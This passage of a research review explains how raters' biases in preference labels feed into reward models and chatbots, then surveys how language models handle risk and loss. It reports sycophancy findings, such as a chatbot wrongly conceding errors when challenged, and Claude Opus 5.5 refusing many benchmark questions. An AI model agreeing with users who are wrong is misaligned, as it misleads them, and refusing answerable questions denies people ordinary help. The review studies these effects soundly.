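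| Measurement artifact: the task or the rater's attention fails | 9% | Scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that merely repeats the prompt | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference: a real attitude, here not yet settled | 2% | Scores of 63 and 85 for agreeing with a claim about insurrectionists | Use it for training |

These are shares of the contradictions, so they don't imply that 57% of all ratings are meaningless. How the contradictions are sorted also depends on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues treat contradictory scores for a greeting as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people so little to have a preference about.

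PluriHarms compared prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of these comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these contradictions are directional, so they don't average out over many labels as random ones would. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and their mean harm rating was −0.65. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Including them therefore makes the combined judgement more permissive.

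The correlation doesn't show that the stricter raters are right. Some of it could be arithmetic, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will seldom give the same item two scores 15 points apart. Removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

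Both datasets contain scores for single items, not comparisons between items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect preferences to be less stable on contested or unfamiliar questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Even when raters judge sensibly, the reward function inferred from their judgements can also be wrong. Reward learning methods are usually built on the assumption that people compare two clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggest that people instead compare regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions.

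Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination and each move costs 1 point. In one clip it makes two moves towards the destination, and in the other it makes two moves away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a learner that adds up rewards expects raters to be indifferent. The regret of a clip, when every action has a certain result, is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

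where V is the best total reward obtainable from a position. If we count only the cost of moving, the clip with the van approaching has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The clip with it driving away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that raters will prefer the first clip.

Knox and colleagues tested this on people recruited online. Participants learned to steer a van around a grid where reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, with small costs and gains along the way. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

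The researchers measured how well each model predicted preferences it had not seen, using a penalty like the one for fitting reward models, where a lower score is better. Guessing scores 0.69, the summed-reward model scored 0.62, and the regret model scored 0.57. The summed-reward model therefore gave the participants' actual choices a typical probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. The improvement was modest, but the regret model also tended to learn better behaviour from small sets of labels. With enough labels, both models learned nearly optimal behaviour.

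Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited regret-based labels would be enough to recover a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one, a property called identifiability. Labels based on summed reward can lack this property. For example, suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning some amount W. A perfectly reliable rater who compares results by summed reward always ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether W is 9, which makes the gamble a bad one, or 11, which makes it a good one. A rater who judges decisions by regret would prefer the safe action when W is 9 and the risky action when W is 11, so the learner could infer from the labels whether to gamble.

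Adding up rewards can also fail when episodes vary in length. Suppose the van loses 1 point with each move. Adding 2 points to every move turns that loss into a gain of 1, but leaves the difference in total reward between equally long clips unchanged. The labels therefore stay the same, even though the van now earns the most by never arriving.

This is misspecification, meaning that the learner makes wrong assumptions about how people choose. The raters' judgements are not distorted. Judging decisions by their quality seems more reasonable than judging them by the points collected so far. However, the human experiment did not test attitudes to risk, because every action in it had a guaranteed result.

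### Mistaken beliefs about the task and the machine

A rater who judges decisions needs to know what those decisions lead to. Suppose the lobby raters weight probabilities correctly and have no loss aversion, but wrongly believe that the risk of a bump is 5% when it is 1%. They will accept the risk only if it saves at least 5.3 seconds, and a learner that uses the true risk will overestimate how bad a bump is by a factor of 5.2. The false belief affects the learned reward much as probability weighting does.

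In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026), Shaheen, West and Zhang showed that such beliefs change people's feedback. In their online game, 211 participants helped a character called Elfie plan a route past holes to a cookie. Some saw a grassy landscape and others an icy one. Shaheen and colleagues then told each participant, at random, either that the ground was stable or that Elfie could slip into a hole if she walked beside one. The goal stayed the same, and nobody saw Elfie carry out a plan.

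Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, by dragging a route to a better position, and by placing obstacles that stopped Elfie and made her plan again. Those who had read about slippery ground favoured routes farther from the holes. The total effect was about one standard deviation in both landscapes, and Shaheen and colleagues found no evidence that it differed between the types of feedback.

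To check whether beliefs caused the effect, they asked participants how likely Elfie was to slip. Changes in the answers accounted for 0.59 of a standard deviation on grass and 0.33 on ice. The rest of the effect could come from beliefs that one question did not capture, or from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The warning was also a much blunter influence on beliefs than most real misunderstandings. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that labels reflect both what people want and what they think will happen.

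Raters may be wrong about the AI system's abilities as well as its surroundings. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The short road is better for an expert driver, but the car that a rater is training may not drive that well. Knox and colleagues' regret model has this problem because it assumes that the best possible decisions will follow each clip. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people instead judge an action by what they believe the trained system will do next.

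They tested whether such beliefs matter by showing one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. After quality checks, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash leaned more towards cautious driving than those who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis also used only answers given with extremely high confidence, so this experiment is weaker evidence than Shaheen and colleagues' experiment.

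Dandekar and colleagues also proved that if a mistaken belief leads a rater to misjudge the long-run value of an action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ / (1 − γ) in total reward, where γ is the weight given to the next step's reward relative to this one's. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point can reduce total reward by up to 10 points. The proof assumes error-free labels and a simple system that follows all of them.

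In a simulation of systems that sometimes acted at random, systems usually scored best when the simulated rater knew how often they did so. A system that acted at random half the time scored −7.4 when the rater knew this and −8.5 when the rater believed it never did. But a system that acted at random 10% of the time scored higher when the rater believed it never did (3.1) than when the rater knew the true rate (1.5).

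### Do raters' working conditions matter?

The same person may also judge differently when exhausted or upset. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation, but they have no data on raters yet. They draw their evidence of strain mostly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and note that it's unclear how often preference raters work in similar conditions.

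Their calculation shows how a modest shift in labels could affect the trained policy. If strain affects 20% of labels and makes a validating answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those cases, a comparison that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, this corresponds to a reward difference of 0.12. Training the policy can magnify that difference, especially if the penalty on drift is weak. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the validating answer by 3.3.

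Shared working conditions would also make the problem harder to measure. If raters work in groups of 200 and their judgements correlate at 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for validating answers will grow the longer they work with disturbing material. They also expect affected chatbots to be unusually validating when a user is distressed but not when the user asks a factual question. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions. Only companies with records of individual raters can test the prediction about exposure.

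Outsiders can test the chatbots. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot with 200 prompts and three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, to check whether their measures of emotional style work. The pilot can't show that strained raters caused that style, because GPT-4o judged the new comparisons used to train Tulu 3, and because a company may make its chatbot warm on purpose.

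### Loss aversion and probability weighting in real labels

None of these studies measures loss aversion or probability weighting in preference labels for language models. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency, and Shaheen and colleagues changed how likely people thought an accident was, not how much weight they gave to a known probability. Researchers have found other distortions in real labels, such as a preference for familiar text. But the claim that chatbot raters treat stated risks as the 1992 formulas predict is still an extrapolation from choices about money.

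A direct test could use the phone insurance question. Raters would compare answers for and against insuring a $400 phone, while the price of the insurance and the chance of the phone breaking varied. The researcher would look for the price at which raters split evenly.

| Chance that the phone breaks | Even split if raters go by average cost | Even split under the 1992 formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 | $10 |
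| 5% | $20 | $33 |
| 25% | $100 | $99 |
| 50% | $200 | $163 |

The test needs questions at several probabilities, because a single question at 25% would not show the distortion. It also can't detect loss aversion, because both options are losses. Testing for that would require raters to compare advice that weighs a possible gain against a possible loss, such as advice on whether to put savings into shares.

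## Which human biases have been traced into trained models?

The best-documented tendencies in real preference labels are preferences for familiar-sounding text, answers that agree with the user, and long or neatly formatted answers. Trained models show similar tendencies, though they may have learned them from human writing rather than from raters.

### Typicality bias

If you ask a chatbot for a joke about coffee five times, it may tell the same one each time. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of this repetitiveness to raters. Psychologists have long known that people like familiar things and tend to trust text that is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters therefore prefer conventional answers to unusual ones that are just as good, which they call typicality bias.

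They measure how typical a text is by the probability that a base model gives it. A base model has learned to predict human writing, so it finds conventional phrases likely. Zhang and colleagues then assume that the reward behind raters' choices has two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π_ref(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r_true is how good the answer really is, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model would produce it. The weight α measures the bias, and 0 means that raters don't care how typical an answer is. (The full formula has a further term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when raters compare two answers.)

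To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and used the Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer in each pair got the higher helpfulness rating. They measured typicality with two different base models and estimated α at 0.57 with one and 0.65 with the other (each ±0.07). If raters would otherwise split evenly between two answers, making one of them more typical by one standard deviation would lead about 59% to prefer it. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

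This is good evidence that raters favour text to which base models assign high probability, but weaker evidence that they misjudge it. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the more predictable one may be easier to follow. If a rater would still prefer the plainer wording on reflection, that preference is not a bias.

The preference for typical answers also appears in GPT-4's labels. In four more datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. The figure was 58% to 60% in one dataset labelled by GPT-4, and 52% to 56% in a dataset of summaries compared by people. These comparisons didn't adjust for correctness.

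### From typical labels to repetitive answers

Training a policy on this reward should make it concentrate on typical answers. The training maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the base model. If k is the strength of that penalty, the ideal policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / k)

So the ideal policy starts from the base model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Substituting the two-part reward gives

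π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / k), where γ = 1 + α/k

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 favours the ones that were already large. Suppose four coffee jokes are equally funny, so r_true is the same for all of them. The table shows how often the policy would tell each one.

| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
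| Base model (γ = 1) | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| γ = 2 (for example, α = 0.1 and k = 0.1) | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| γ = 6 (for example, α = 0.5 and k = 0.1) | 84% | 15% | 1% | 0.02% |

We can't put the HelpSteer estimates directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole text. For an answer of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With k = 0.1, γ would then be about 1.06, not 6.7. Even a γ of 1.06 can matter, because long texts differ greatly in total probability. But the derivation is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

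Zhang and colleagues also measured how much variety a model lost during training. They asked successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 to write poems, and scored how much the poems for each prompt differed in meaning. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preference labels. About 70% of the loss came before the model learned from any preference labels. Even the later loss is weak evidence about human raters, because GPT-4o helped produce the labels.

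Typicality alone would sharpen the base model's preferences without changing its favourite answer. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that, on a set of prompts about numerical distributions, chat models gave their most likely token 66% of the probability on average, compared with 28% for base models, but the two versions of a model had the same favourite in only 48% of cases. Something other than sharpening must have changed the favourite in the other cases.

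Much of the lost variety seems to be recoverable. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The evidence for typicality bias is strongest in the human labels, because Zhang and colleagues inferred the reward model's role from algebra, and other parts of training could explain much of the repetitiveness.

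### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five chatbots from three companies. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters reward answers that match a user's beliefs, using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model based on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices in pairs it hadn't seen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed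 the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

Some of that agreement could be appropriate, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones, using a language model to judge each claim's validity and how much each answer agreed with it. Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

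| Dataset | Raters | Overall gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Raters' overall preference for agreement is weak, and part of it is reasonable. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims looks like a real distortion, but raters for Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way. The datasets differ in their raters, questions and instructions, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference.

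Reasonable labels could also produce a sycophantic reward model. If most users in the data are right, raters will mostly reward agreement for good reasons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model may learn a broader link between agreement and reward from these ratings. It could then reward agreement with users who are wrong, even though no rater made a mistake.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for about 30% to 40% of prompts.

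They then used a reward model to pick the best of N answers from a chatbot, a simple form of optimisation. Sycophancy increased with N on prompts where the scores favoured agreement and decreased with N on prompts where they favoured correction. This is good evidence that the reward model's scores affect behaviour.

Shapira and colleagues use a proof to link labels to scores. With unlimited data that fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the raters' log-odds favour them on average. Agreeing answers can therefore score lower on average even if a majority of raters prefer them in most comparisons. Suppose an agreeing answer competes with ten corrections. Raters prefer it to nine of them 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth correction to it 99% of the time. The log-odds are +0.41 in each of the first nine comparisons and −4.6 in the last, so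 their average is about −0.1, and corrections score higher on average.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to tracing sycophancy from labels to behaviour. After analysing HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, they optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Because that reward model was trained only partly on human labels, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the increase came from people.

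Sycophancy also has sources other than human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with an AI judge in place of raters. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions stressed values such as empathy and social harmony than when the instructions played them down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions. They also found that putting a profile of the user before the question, without any training, increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) report in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that base models already lean towards an answer suggested in the prompt.

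### Length, lists and confident tone

Raters' preferences for style are easier to isolate, because an experimenter can rewrite an answer without changing its content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make answers longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. For each feature, they compared the choices of four reward models on 100 pairs of answers with the majority vote of three people on each pair.

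The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, people slightly disliked the five features, while a reward model liked them. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. The gap was largest for jargon and vagueness, where the reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs. For length, the reward models preferred the padded version 60.1% of the time.

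People liked lists and similar structure about as much as the reward models did on the rewritten pairs. The models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of those pairs. In Skywork, the collection of preference data they had learned from, the structured answer was labelled as better in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had such structure. Comparing the two percentages misleadingly suggests that the models greatly exaggerated a human preference, because the percentages come from different sets of pairs.

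The evidence that reward models exaggerate a bias in their labels is stronger for jargon. Skywork's labels favoured the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models chose jargon much more often than people did on the same rewritten pairs. Some of Skywork's labels come from AI systems, so the 54.4% doesn't reflect human judgements alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was labelled as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so labels can change these preferences.

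The reward models favoured flattery no more than people did. Chatbots acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore make this bias worse.

There is less evidence on confident tone. Jargon can make an answer sound expert, but that is only one way to sound confident. Yao and colleagues measured how certain models were of their answers to multiple-choice questions. Released chatbots typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1, well above their accuracy. This doesn't show that raters reward a confident tone, because a model can be certain of an answer without sounding confident, and in two model families certainty had already grown during training on example answers.

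### Reward models that score every word

Many reward models are small enough for researchers to test exhaustively on very short answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

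When the models were asked for the best thing, their scores separated pleasant words from each other more sharply than unpleasant ones. When they were asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal. Christian and colleagues compare this to a human framing effect in which people pay more attention to the attractions of two holidays when choosing which to take, and more to the drawbacks when choosing which to cancel.

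The resemblance doesn't require an inherited bias, because a reward model that had learned to make fine distinctions only among plausible answers would show the same pattern. "Murder" and "torture" are both hopeless answers to a question about the best thing ever, so there is little need to score them differently. The same applies to "love" and "joy" when the question asks for the worst thing.

Frequent words also tended to score higher. After adjusting for how pleasant each word was, Christian and colleagues found this in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". This looks like typicality bias, the human tendency to like what is familiar. However, they suspect that the effect came from the base models.

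### Why a resemblance doesn't prove descent from raters

A reward model could plausibly pick up a typicality bias from the language model it is built on, even if the raters had none. Engineers usually make a reward model by taking an existing language model, changing its output from text to a score, and training it on the preference labels. The reward model keeps much of what the language model had learned, including which words are common, so it could score typical text higher.

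Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from different language models on identical labels with identical settings. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love", so the difference can't have come from the labels. The original language models' probabilities for these words differed in the same way.

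More labels reduced the difference but didn't always remove it. With about 77,000 labels, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With about 100,000, the Llama and Gemma reward models became similar, but one built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both.

A bias from the base model may still come from humans, but it would come from the people who wrote the model's training text rather than from raters. Hiring more careful raters fixes a bias that came from careless ones, but it may do little about a preference for common words that the reward model had before it was trained on any labels.

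The experiment detects only differences between base models, so it would miss a bias that all of them share. It therefore doesn't show that every shared tendency comes from the base model. Testing the influence of raters requires changing the labels rather than the base model, for example by deliberately biasing them.

### How a small majority becomes near-uniform behaviour

If 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user and 45% prefer a correction, a Bradley–Terry reward model with β = 1 scores the agreeing answer 0.20 higher. The policy is trained only on these scores, so it gets more reward for agreeing even though the raters were almost evenly divided.

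The formula for the ideal policy implies that training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.20 / k), where k is the strength of the penalty on drift. The table shows how often the policy would agree if the base model agreed half the time.

| Share of raters who prefer agreement | Score advantage | Policy agrees, k = 1 | Policy agrees, k = 0.3 | Policy agrees, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 66% | 88% |
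| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 79% | 98% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 94% | 99.98% |

At k = 1, the policy reproduces the split among raters. With a weaker penalty, it gives the answer the majority prefers nearly every time, whether or not the majority is misjudging. For example, if 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, both groups may have good reasons, but at k = 0.1 the policy would give long answers only 2% of the time.

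The base model's behaviour matters too. If it agreed with the user only 1% of the time, a 55% majority at k = 0.1 would raise that to about 7%, not 88%. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result:

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(r / k)) / E[exp(r / k)]

A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for any other, r is the score, and Cov and E are the covariance and average over the base model's answers. Agreement becomes more common when agreeing answers are overrepresented among high-scoring answers. The exponential gives the highest scores most of the weight, especially when k is small, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

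Real training usually stops short of this ideal policy, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts. The score also combines many preferences, and optimisation amplifies their total. Suppose agreement adds 0.2 to an answer's score, but correcting the user's mistake adds 0.3 for accuracy. The correction scores 0.1 higher. At k = 0.1, a policy that began by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 27% of the time, even though the reward still contains the raters' bias towards agreement. This could explain why optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others in Sharma and colleagues' experiments.

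## Do current language models treat loss and risk as people do?

In simple gambles with stated odds, the newest language models mostly pick the option with the higher average payoff, while people often don't. These models show little or no loss aversion. Many models do choose differently when a question presents the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, but their choices sometimes shift in the opposite direction from people's. There is much less evidence on rare events, where probability weighting matters most.

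### How researchers measure a model's attitude to risk

The simplest measure is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that someone values as much as a gamble. Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks a model to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount that varies from question to question. A risk-neutral model, which chooses by average payoff alone, would switch from the gamble to the sure amount at 10 tokens. A model that switches at a lower amount, such as 7, is risk-averse. The 1992 prospect theory formulas give this gamble a certainty equivalent of about 7.5.

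A certainty equivalent doesn't show why someone is cautious. A person who settles for 7 tokens may give a 50% chance too little weight, or may value the second ten tokens less than the first. To separate these explanations, researchers offer many gambles and fit the parameters of prospect theory to the choices. They need gambles that mix gains with losses to estimate loss aversion (λ), and gambles at several probabilities to estimate probability weighting.

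Researchers can also describe the same outcomes as gains or as losses. A programme that is certain to save 200 of 600 people is also certain to let 400 die. People tend to choose such a programme when told that 200 will be saved, and to gamble on saving everyone when told that 400 will die. This framing effect shows that the reference point matters, but it doesn't measure λ, which cancels when every outcome is a loss.

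### The move towards risk neutrality

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, measured certainty equivalents for nine models from eight developers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All its gambles had even odds. It also compared successive OpenAI models on the 20-token gamble, offering 5 to 15 guaranteed tokens instead, in steps of one, and repeating each choice 50 times.

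| Model | Certainty equivalent (tokens) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.57 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.29 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.49 |

A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 on this test. It gambles when the sure amount is 9 and can take the sure amount at 10, so its switching point is estimated as the midpoint. GPT-5.6 is almost exactly risk-neutral here. GPT-4.1's score is close to the 7.5 that the 1992 formulas predict for people, but one gamble isn't enough to show that the model was cautious for the same reasons as people.

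OpenAI's smaller models changed less smoothly. The smallest became more cautious at first, falling from 8.97 tokens to 7.06 by GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

Mikaelson and colleagues also checked how much the answers varied when they repeated or rearranged the question. The table gives the variation in tokens.

| Model | Standard deviation across repeats | Shift when the options swap places | Shift when the sure amounts appear together instead of separately |
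|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's "stability" scores measure spread, so a lower score means a more stable model. The text describes Opus 5 as substantially more stable than the other three models, but the table shows that it was the least stable.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models have become steadier because they increasingly calculate the average payoff and act on it. This calculation gives the same answer however someone words the question. Earlier GPT models were indeed closer to neutral when they wrote out their reasoning first.

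Older models could already calculate average payoffs, though. Mikaelson and colleagues used two other language models to classify 13,538 replies that rejected the option with the higher average payoff. All but three of the models studied stated an average payoff in at least 93% of these replies, and the figure was rarely wrong. Older models more often gave the details of the story more weight than the average. Among replies that chose the option with the higher average, the share that ignored the story completely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

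### Where models are still cautious

GPT-5.6 is more cautious when the stakes are high. In one test, each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, and the average ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 was neutral at $10 but would give up about 8% of the average for certainty at $10 million. With the same $10 million average, Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 24%, so it would take a sure $7.6 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. People also tend to become more cautious as stakes rise. This caution needn't be a distortion, because an extra $5 million usually changes a person's life less than the first $5 million.

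Some models also become more cautious when they choose for a person. The table shows certainty equivalents for the 20-token gamble.

| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a human | Choosing for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
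| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

The researchers asked the models to estimate what the human would prefer, so Kimi K3's low figure may reflect an accurate prediction that people dislike risk rather than its own aversion to risk.

Claude Opus 5 is the main exception to the trend. It was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, whereas GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only when investing a pension fund. In that scenario, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 6% return over an even chance of 12% or 2%. Its stated reason was that a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them.

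In another scenario, Opus 5 could choose between making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and taking an even chance of making 80 or 10. It chose the 14, although the gamble's average was 45, and wrote that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake. A low certainty equivalent is evidence of risk aversion only if the model wants more of what the gamble offers, so if Opus 5 doesn't consider more independence better, this choice is not evidence of its attitude to risk.

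The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their analysis. They describe it as showing more extreme risk aversion, but refusing to answer isn't the same as choosing the safe option. Opus 5.5 refused the question about independent decisions 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. The researchers think it was reacting to the wording, so its attitude to risk remains unmeasured. The results for the two Claude models also mean we can't assume that later generations will continue the trend towards risk neutrality.

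Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also found models cautious about investments. They asked twelve models to choose between assets, and all twelve were risk-averse. A typical question offered an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't write out any reasoning. But the question stated each expected return, so a failure to calculate it can't explain their caution. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that models were probably trained on a good deal of specific investment advice, which could make them cautious with portfolios but not with abstract tokens.

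Buchanan and Foster also found that the strength of these preferences was unstable. Moving an asset to a different place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and so could adding a third asset that was plainly worse than the others.

### Loss aversion

The 20-token gamble can't measure loss aversion, because its worst result is winning nothing. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, included losses. They had nine models choose between sure amounts and even-odds gambles for sums between £0.20 and £12, and fitted prospect theory to the choices. The estimates of λ, the weight given to losses relative to gains, ranged from 0.88 to 1.59.

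If we ignore the curvature of the value function, a model with a λ of 1.59 would accept a coin toss that could lose it £10 only if it could win at least £15.90. A model with a λ of 0.88 would need only £8.80. Tversky and Kahneman's median student would need £22.50, and someone with the average λ from Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis would need £19.60. Every model was less loss-averse than both human benchmarks, although the λ of the most loss-averse model was within the range of some lower human estimates.

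Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. When the two were equal, most models usually took the sure amount. This could be slight risk aversion or just a way to break ties.

Other studies have produced much less consistent values of λ. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, fitted prospect theory to seven models and got values from 0.01 to 4.00. Larger models' choices generally fitted the theory better, but their λ values did not converge. For two of the seven, the fit was too poor by the researchers' own standard to interpret the parameters.

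The highest λ, 4.00, came from GPT-5-Mini. Wang and colleagues had told it not to calculate expected values, the method that seems to make recent models neutral. In Marks and Vollberg's more detailed analysis, the related GPT-5-nano had a λ of at most 1.04. The models and gambles also differed, so the instruction may not be the only reason for the gap.

Estimates of λ can vary even for a single model. Wang and colleagues estimated it at 1.21 for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, tested a compressed version and got 1.54. When they told it to answer as a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly, λ dropped to 0.80 in both cases. An instruction unrelated to money thus moved the model from mild loss aversion to giving gains more weight than losses. A single λ therefore describes a model only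 under particular test conditions.

### Gain and loss wordings

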